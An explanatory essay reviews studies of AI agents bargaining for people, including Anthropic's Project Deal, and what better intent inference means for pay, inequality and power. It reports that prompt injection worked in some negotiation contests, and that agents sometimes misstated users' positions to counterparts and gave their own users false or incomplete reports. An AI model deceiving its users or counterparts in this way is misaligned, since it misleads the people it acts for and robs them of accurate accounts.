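Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025, in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the basis of each agent's instructions, so nobody had to write a prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. Each person had $100 to spend on real goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

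The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus market, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how the choice of model and aggressive instructions affected results.

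| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| | Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| | Price of the same item, when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| | Price of the same item, when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions instead of others | Chance that a listed item sells | 5.2 points | 0.43 |
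| | Price when selling, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| | Price when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The average price was about $20, so a better model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. The difference was sometimes much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

If the effects on sellers and buyers simply add up, these estimates imply that an item sells for $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. They also imply that the advantages nearly cancel out when both sides have Opus, with a price only 23 cents higher than when both have Haiku. Some of Opus users' extra deals may also have come at the expense of Haiku users, since each item could be sold only once. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, so giving everyone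 a better agent did not clearly increase trade.

People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did, at 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants missed the disadvantage even though the survey showed them the results of all four markets. In ordinary trade a person sees only one result, and people who don't know that their agent is worse are unlikely to pay for a better one or press for rules about unequal agents.

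### Did the interview make the difference?

In the car market, people's instructions mattered a lot and the choice of model hardly at all, whereas in Project Deal the model mattered and aggressive instructions had no detectable effect. One explanation is that Claude's interview drew out much of what people would otherwise have had to specify in a prompt, since even someone who would have written a poor prompt could answer questions about prices and wishes. If so, elicitation removes much of the advantage of specifying well but not the advantage of having the better model.

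Project Deal is weak evidence for this because no participant wrote their own prompt, so it can't show what the interview changed. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, who probably differed less in specification skill than the public does. They were trading cheap things with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. The task also differed from the one in the car market, where agents argued over one price with one opponent. In Project Deal, agents had to find trading partners for more than 500 items, and a stronger model may help more with that.

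The results on aggressive instructions don't settle the question either. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was associated with the asking prices they had given in the interview, which were about $26 higher on average. They may have owned better things, or they may have gained by naming a high price, which is itself an instruction. Anthropic's estimated effects on the chance of a sale are similar, at 6.6 percentage points for Opus and 5.2 for aggressive instructions, but the second is far less certain because each person had only one set of instructions, while many had both models.

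A larger contest suggests why aggression might show no overall effect. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but more often reached an impasse, while warmth was associated with better results. Prompt injection, which means planting text in a message so that the other side's agent obeys it as an instruction, also worked well in some negotiations. An agent wouldn't learn this tactic by interviewing its user about what they want to buy, so an expert could keep an advantage that has little to do with expressing intent.

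*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, outside bargaining, of two ways the same people can communicate their preferences to an AI agent. Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain prize or a chance of a larger one, and then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. They later made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of these later choices from people's own prompts and 74% from their earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from a prompt.

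When an AI placed in the participants' position wrote the prompts, the agents did about as well as those given past choices. So informative prompts were possible, but people struggled to write them. Choices worked better than prompts for about half the participants, worse for a quarter and equally well for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they didn't pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

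This result supports the idea that eliciting preferences can replace some specification skill. But the average gain was only three percentage points, and a lottery, unlike bargaining, involves no opponent. An assistant also has to offer the better method by default, since people can't tell which one suits them.

### What a better model wins

As in Project Deal, stronger agents tend to get better prices in other experiments. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents bargain over consumer products and found that more capable ones earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents pay around 2% more.

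Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separate the value that agents create from the way they divide it. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product, the seller did not, and they bargained over how much to buy and what to pay. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the best possible joint result, and the weakest tier achieved 91.0%. One side took a loss in 19.2% of the weakest tier's contracts and in none of the strongest models' contracts. Stronger models therefore produced absolute gains that both sides can share.

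An agent's share of the value depended on more than its general ability. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got a larger share. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. When the companies' best models sold to one another, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the value and Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27%, although Qwen is also highly capable. A person who chose an agent by its general abilities could therefore still get a poor deal.

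Liang and Xu also told each agent how much its side would lose from delay, and this setting explained 90% of the variation in shares that came from the experiment's design. Users can describe themselves as more patient than they are, and the best setting depends on the model and the side of the deal. Knowing this is a form of specification skill. An interview could even leave a user worse off, because an honest answer to "How soon do you need it?" might weaken the agent's position.

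A truthful budget can have the same effect. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buying agents with larger budgets compromised more readily, even though they were told to get the lowest price. Agents with smaller budgets got significantly bigger discounts on the same products. A novice who says they can afford $22,000 for the car may therefore pay more than a skilled user who gives the agent a lower figure. The agents understood the number but treated it as an amount they were free to spend. Better intent inference would help if it led agents to treat a budget as a limit, because users would no longer have to hide it.

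Which side a person is on can also matter more than how well their agent argues. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held money and another asked for some of it. Across 1,049 games among fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewording the request led to equivalent results. The study covers only one game, in which the holder was told to keep the money, so requesters may have more influence in other settings.

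### How much to hand over

Project Deal's agents never consulted their users after the interview. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of consultation in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven games. In the basic version, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and constraints and bargained alone. In the other versions, a language model played the user, and the agent could ask it questions before and during the negotiation.

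Agents with an involved user won 13.7% more on average than agents bargaining alone. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in an opening conversation, and there was no gain when the user replied to everything with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". An interview at the start, like Project Deal's, may therefore provide about half the benefit of staying involved. The gain depends on the user having something useful to say, and Pan and colleagues did not test whether novices do.

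Much of the gain probably came from the other side, whose user was absent. The gain averaged 36% in a game about a single price and 26% in one about splitting $100, but was close to zero in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Agents with a user present made firmer demands and conceded in smaller steps. They sometimes misrepresented what the user wanted. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

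Agents also misinformed their own users. In about 13% of games, an agent's report contradicted the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In one game, the agent pressed its user to accept a price by saying the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. Skill at checking an agent's claims is little help here, because users couldn't see what the agents wrote to each other. The share of games with such reports ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. A person with a worse agent may get both a worse deal and a less accurate account of it.

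Handing the bargaining over completely to an agent can still work well when the agent is better at it than the person. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people each played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. The same underlying AI acted as an adviser that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on the player's own move in another, and a delegate that could move for the player in the third.

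Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. Groups with the adviser or the coach did hardly better than those without AI. Players sent only 71% of the adviser's proposals unchanged, and their changes reduced the benefit. Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser next time, and only 19% the delegate.

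The delegate seemed to help people who didn't use it, too. Players who made all their own offers in those games gained 0.218 on average, on a scale where 1 is everything the group could gain. Players who used the delegate for at least one offer gained 0.201, and players in groups without AI gained 0.179. Delegates tended to propose larger trades that were good for both sides, so their opponents benefited as well. The evidence is tentative, because none of these gains is reliable after allowing for the number of comparisons that Zhu and colleagues made. The experiment also didn't include unequal agents, since everyone in a game had access to the same one.

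### Finding better terms for both sides

Agents can create more value if they learn what each side cares about. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay that Imas co-wrote, argues that using AI to draw out people's preferences matches them better, though they will still need markets once everyone has an agent. But revealing a preference can hurt a negotiator. A buyer who needs a website address for a product launch next week won't say so, because the seller could hold out for more money.

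Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, avoid this problem by having an AI interview people after they have agreed a price. They put 344 people into pairs to negotiate the sale of a web address that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half the experiment, the pair's own agreement was final. In the other half, a GPT-4.1 assistant read the negotiation, interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted it. The buyer could safely mention the launch date to the assistant, because the seller couldn't use it to reopen the price.

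Pairs adopted the revised deal 87% of the time. Participants with the assistant also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the agreement was fairer. The proposals seldom changed the price but added other terms, which people's own agreements had almost never included.

With earlier software, people had to enter their preferences as numbers before they negotiated, and the program then suggested improvements to their deals. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that this kind of bargaining is easier for people who can't describe their preferences formally when an assistant can infer their interests from ordinary conversation.

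However, people may accept a proposal that isn't better. As in the experiment on clarifying questions, they may accept a text more readily because the assistant has just asked them what they want. Participants could also paste their interests from the instructions for their role, whereas people in a real sale would have to work out their interests themselves. And because the interview comes after people agree on a price, it can't help those who agreed to a bad one.

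## What would a shift in advantage mean for pay and for the concentration of power?

A wage depends partly on how easily the employer could replace the worker. Suppose a firm pays its experienced bookkeeper £22 an hour and a newcomer £13, and a better assistant lets them produce equally good reconciliations. The firm might replace the bookkeeper with another newcomer at £13. Or it might find that she can now do both jobs, because she no longer has to explain each one to the assistant, and let the newcomer go. The skill gap closes in both cases, but a different person loses their job.

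### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain why the same technology can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which take specialised knowledge and some of which almost anyone can do. Workers must be able to do every task that isn't automated. If automation removes the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment grows and pay falls. If it removes the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises while employment falls.

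Their main example compares two kinds of clerk in the United States whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

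Software took over filing and arithmetic, the easy parts of bookkeeping, and left the difficult reconciliations. Stock clerks lost the hard parts of their job, tracking and pricing, to inventory systems and scanners, and kept the counting and shelving. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in task descriptions, treating rare words specific to one field as a sign of specialised knowledge. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%.

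These averages include only people who were still in the job. If the worst-paid bookkeepers left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson also accept that bookkeeping jobs may have disappeared because firms didn't need more of the work, rather than because fewer people qualified for it.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Routine coding is an easy part of a senior engineer's job but the main skill a junior engineer is paid for. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, and perhaps to draw in people who know what they want to build but lack technical skills. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports one piece of evidence for this mechanism. A study of job postings in 39 countries found that, after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could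 do the lower-skill tasks.

Specification can be the expert or the inexpert part of a job. For a bookkeeper, turning rules she already knows into exact instructions is a chore, so an assistant that does this for her should protect or raise her pay. For someone whose job is mainly to write such instructions, the same assistant takes over the expert part. If the assistant also learns the rules of bookkeeping, the bookkeeper could end up like the taxi drivers Thompson describes to MIT Sloan. Once satellite navigation could provide the routes, there were many more drivers and they earned less.

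### AI that advises and AI that works alone

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents a model in which the effect on pay also depends on whether the AI can work without a person. Each person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who can help only a limited number of them. Every firm can use the same AI, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. The model compares an AI that can only answer workers' questions with one that can also do the work itself.

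The table shows earnings calculated from their equations, using the settings from their charts. Knowledge is spread evenly across people, and answering one question takes half as long as doing one job. A solved problem is worth 1.

| | Knows nothing | Solves half | Solves 85% | Solves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| AI that solves 42.5% and can work alone | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
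| AI that solves 85% and can work alone | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% and can only advise | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

An AI that can only advise is almost free because it has no other use. If each solved problem is worth 1, a person who knows nothing can solve 85% of problems with its help and keep the full 0.85. If the same AI can work alone, it can earn 0.85, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay that much for its time. It can help two beginners at once, so each pays 0.425 and keeps 0.425. The most knowledgeable people prefer AI that can work alone because they can supervise many copies of it, whereas an AI that only advises competes with them to answer questions.

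In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable person earns 4.4 times as much as the least knowledgeable without AI, 1.5 times as much when the AI only advises, and 4.7 times as much when the same AI can work alone. Total output is higher when it can work alone, so they conclude that limiting AI's autonomy would reduce inequality but also lower output.

In the studies where novices caught up, the AI mostly gave advice. An assistant that needs careful instructions can't replace the person who gives them, but one that can act on a vague request is closer to a worker. Better intent inference could therefore help novices do the work and still reduce what they earn from it. The model leaves out differences in skill with AI, and its best-paid people are safe only while they know more than the AI, so they would lose too if it could solve every problem.

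### Junior hiring since ChatGPT

Employment figures give some idea of how beginners are doing outside experiments. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The August 2026 revision, with data to June 2026, puts the gap at 19% and finds no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap is relative, so if employment in both groups of occupations had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would now be at about 89, a fall of 11%.

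In the 2025 version, the change was mainly in the number of jobs and hardly in pay, and mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. Autor and Thompson had expected lower pay for junior engineers and possibly more jobs. The result looks more like competition from a machine that does beginners' work, although everyone in Ide and Talamàs's model still has some work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study in which firms that adopted AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired fewer.

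Economists disagree about the cause. According to Fortune (2026), Google's economists pointed to interest rates, while others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology firms. Brynjolfsson replied that "whatever it is, it's not going away". *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that the estimate from payroll records shrinks when researchers account for education, and that part of the decline came before generative AI. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that their 2025 result held when excluding technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. *Young Workers in Jobs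 Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar relative decline among the youngest workers in public data.

The evidence from job advertisements is no clearer. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. But it also reports that employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026. People with at least ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, so beginners also face competition from experienced workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues) describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

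Some of the decline in junior hiring is therefore probably due to AI, but nobody has established how much, and these data don't separate the effect of better intent inference from that of other improvements in AI. Managers seem to see limits to replacing beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the tasks were more complex.

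### Does the advantage spread to everyone?

If exact instructions stop mattering, people who are good at writing them lose an advantage. On the most hopeful account, everyone else gains it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, note that ChatGPT spread through low- and middle-income countries much faster than earlier, more technical AI tools because people could use it in ordinary language. They expect technical skill to matter less as people delegate harder tasks this way. A newcomer would then get a good script from a one-sentence request, and so would everyone else.

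This depends on access. Sharp and colleagues divide availability into two parts. An agent has to exist and be legal in a person's country, and the person has to be able to afford it and use it in their own language. Anthropic's March 2026 report shows that some gaps in Claude use per working-age person are narrowing and others are widening.

| Share of per-person Claude use | Earlier | February 2026 |
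|---|---|---|
| Top 20 countries | 45% (November 2025) | 48% |
| Top 10 US states | 40% (November 2025) | 38% |
| Top 5 US states | 30% (August 2025) | 24% |

If people in every state used Claude equally, ten states would account for about 20% of per-person use. Anthropic estimates that states will reach roughly equal use in five to nine years at the current pace, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. Use is not converging across countries. People in countries with little Claude use may use other assistants, and the figures count conversations but don't show who benefits from them.

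Anthropic suggests that early adoption may reinforce itself if people learn to use AI well by using it. As an earlier section showed, the evidence that practice makes people much better is weak, so latecomers may lose less than this suggests. The bigger problem for the hopeful account is that a skill everyone has no longer earns anyone a higher wage.

### Does it pass to people who know the subject?

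When anyone can get a script written, knowing what the script should do becomes the scarce part of the job. Anthropic's study of Claude Code supports this, since a coding background made little difference to success but apparent knowledge of the task mattered a lot. Autor and Thompson's view that senior engineers can concentrate on design once AI writes the routine code also supports it.

This advantage lasts only as long as the AI lacks the knowledge. Autor and Thompson expect, for instance, that as AI gets better at diagnosis, doctors' pay will fall and nurses will take on work that only doctors may do now, if the law allows it. They also note that in chess, a person and a computer together beat either alone only briefly, until computers improved enough that the person no longer helped. The bookkeeper's knowledge of her own firm should stay valuable longer, but usually only that firm will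 pay for it.

Experts also need successors, as Brookings warned, and firms cannot all rely on hiring people trained elsewhere. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading South Korean technology companies stopped recruiting beginners in annual cohorts and that entry-level jobs made up 4.4% of the sector's postings, though it cautions that AI may not be the cause. Fewer trained successors would make today's experts scarcer and better paid. Autor and Thompson think that apprenticeships, residencies and simulators could replace the lost training if experts remain valuable enough to justify the expense.

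### Does it pass to people who can pay for better or more agents?

If skill at writing instructions no longer gives some users an advantage, having more or better agents might. Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the unequal power and outcomes that result from differences in the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, and its access to tools such as databases and payment systems. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to tools to matter most. People who bargained through a weaker model in Project Deal got worse prices and did not notice. The strongest models also seem to be used more for better-paid work already. Anthropic found that among paying Claude users, the share of conversations that used Opus, its most capable type of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional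 $10 in the hourly wage for the task. Among developers who connect Claude to their own software, it rose by 2.8 points. Every paying user of the app could choose Opus, so this is partly because people save it for hard tasks.

The number of agents matters because several can attempt the same task. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding an error in a contract, the chance that at least one of ten agents searching independently finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of adding similar agents shrinks quickly. Someone also has to recognise which reports are right, so skill at checking still matters.

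Sharp and colleagues argue that agents could deepen existing divides or reduce them. A large firm could train better agents on its own data, attract more customers and so gather more data. Wealthy people could use premium agents to get more out of health systems and courts, and political groups could flood public consultations with automated responses. But agents could also fill in forms for people who never claim the benefits they are entitled to, compare prices, spot deceptive offers, and let a small firm do work that used to take a large staff. Sharp and colleagues are unsure whether the narrowing that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond and others found applies to agents, because it came from tools that assisted people and not from agents that run whole processes.

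Falling prices are the best objection to this account. If a cheap agent can do most of what people need, the premium version adds little. This objection holds for tasks that can only be done so well, such as filling in a tax form correctly, but it is weaker for bargaining, where an upgrade that only one side can afford still gives that side an advantage, as in the car sale.

### Does it pass to the firms that set defaults and hold histories?

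When a user leaves a detail unspecified, someone else decides it, often through defaults like those in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users made more of these decisions when they had to write exact requests. An assistant that needs fewer instructions gives its developer more influence over the result, such as which payment service a new online shop uses.

Better inference also depends on knowing the user, which gives people a reason to stay with one provider. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has learned her firm's habits from three years of corrections. A rival is just as capable and £10 a month cheaper, but it would take six months to learn the same habits, and during that time she would spend two extra hours a month on corrections. If her time is worth £20 an hour, switching would cost her £240, and she would need two years of the lower price to recover it. Her current provider can therefore charge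 more than the rival without losing her.

An agent could also carry its user's preferences from one service to another. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents which people control could make switching easier and reduce dependence on platforms' defaults. Some preferences take little time to relearn. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent learned as much from two earlier choices as from a written description. A firm's accounting habits take longer to relearn. Neither Pattison and colleagues nor Sharp and colleagues measure how much people lose by switching.

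Whether agents can move freely depends partly on the websites they visit. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its agent. A preliminary ruling in that case suggests that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, a company could admit its own agent and block others that its customers would prefer. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also expect the effects on markets to depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

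The four accounts can all be partly true. Textbook knowledge could spread to everyone while local knowledge stays with experts. In bargaining, the advantage seems most likely to go to whoever has the better agent. Developers gain influence over unstated choices in any case, and competition between them determines how much they can earn from it.

### Does power depend on skilled people's cooperation?

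People in charge have always needed others to carry out their orders, and this has limited what they could do. If the owner of the small firm wants to hide a bad year from the bank, he has to ask the bookkeeper, who might refuse, ask for the order in writing or tell the auditor. Even if she agrees, he depends on her silence. Ordinary accounting software didn't change this, because someone who understood the books still had to turn "make the year look better" into exact entries. An agent that could work out the entries from that instruction would replace the person who might have refused. The same reasoning applies to a government that needs officials to draw up lists of its opponents.

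On this argument, intent inference matters separately from raw ability, because the owner of a capable machine that needs exact instructions still depends on the people who can write them.

Autor and Thompson fear for democracy for a related reason. Workers in rich economies receive about 60% of the value added as pay. If human labour lost its scarcity, income would go to the few people who own the machines. Citizens would be claimants instead of contributors, and Autor and Thompson doubt that democracy would last long. They think the crisis could come well before AI replaced all human work. Their argument concerns income and ownership, but the bookkeeper's power comes from being able to say no, and she could lose that power while keeping her salary.

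The owner still needs skilled people. Given vague requests, today's agents miss requirements that a specialist would meet, so someone has to check the work. Agents also showed little restraint in the tests on computer tasks, breaking a rule every time the request left out the restriction, whereas a person might have asked first.

Developers can also build refusal into an agent. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above the user's instructions, so a model can refuse to falsify accounts, as the bookkeeper would. That would preserve a check on the owner, but it would move the decision about when to refuse from many employees, each with their own conscience, to a few companies.

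Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken those companies' control. They also give capable agents to the owner's opponents, such as an employee who suspects fraud or a journalist who investigates it. But anyone who runs such a model can also retrain it not to refuse. Sharp and colleagues point out that once the model is free, computing power and engineering skill limit what users can do, and richer users have more of both.

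Competition between suppliers stops one company from dictating terms to everyone, but it also lets an owner whose agent refuses an order look for another that won't. Lower prices help people with little money defend themselves, for instance by challenging an unfair charge. But if the price of an agent halves, a company with £10,000 to spend and a customer with £10 can both run twice as many, so the company still has a thousand times as many. The customer catches up only on tasks where extra agents add little.

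Legal limits are the strongest objection in cases like the bookkeeper's. The owner remains responsible for false accounts no matter who enters them, many larger companies must have an outside auditor, and a typed order may leave a record that a private conversation wouldn't. The law gives less protection against people who can change it or decide when to enforce it. Sharp and colleagues add that technology may move faster than institutions can adapt, and that powerful firms may come to influence their regulators.

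### What could be done about unequal agents?

Sharp and colleagues propose research into guaranteeing everyone a decent agent, which they call universal basic agency. They base the idea on the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, which are things people need whatever they want from life. The agent would have to be good enough to make a real difference, not just formally available. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues also list difficulties with the idea. Governments have a mixed record with digital services, and a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. It is also hard to know what to regulate while agents are new, or to change anything once they are established.

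Giving everyone at least a basic agent would help most with tasks such as claiming benefits, where one person's success takes nothing from another. It would help less with bargaining. Tenants with basic agents would be better off than with none, but still at a disadvantage against a landlord with a premium one.

A market could instead match agents of similar capability, as chess tournaments pair players by rating, so that neither side had the better agent. Sharp and colleagues do not propose this, though they do suggest measuring how agents of different tiers perform against each other, which any matching scheme would need. Matching may not work, for several reasons. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, general ability did not reliably predict an agent's share of the value when models came from different companies, so ratings would have to be based on bargaining results. Pairs of weak agents also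 wasted more of the possible gains, so matching them with each other would make some people's deals fairer but less valuable overall. Someone who needs a particular flat has to deal with its landlord, however good the landlord's agent is. And people with strong agents would have an incentive to make them look weak during the rating.

Giving both sides the same agent avoids the rating problem. The all-Opus version of Project Deal came close to this, and the advantages of buyers and sellers nearly cancelled out. A marketplace could require this arrangement for trades on its own site, but it would then control the agent on both sides, which is the concentration of power that other remedies try to prevent. Sharp and colleagues also warn that limiting how powerful an agent may be could hold back innovation.

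Pattison and colleagues want to protect people's right to choose their own agent. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, that platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and that any restriction should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. Websites have reasons to resist, since automated traffic can burden their servers and they can't always tell a customer's agent from a program that copies their content. The proposal would reduce platforms' power more than AI developers' power, because a person who can use an agent anywhere may still be unable to move its memory to another developer.

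Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth, so that people whose labour loses value would own part of what replaces it. The shares would have to be large, carry voting rights and be hard to sell to the rich, and spreading ownership this widely would take decades. Autor and Thompson also propose wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. An American scheme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference for a limited period. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments, and the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. Wage insurance would help a bookkeeper who has to take a newcomer's wage, but not a newcomer who never got the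 job. Autor and Thompson add that these measures wouldn't help most of the world's workers, whose governments can't afford them.
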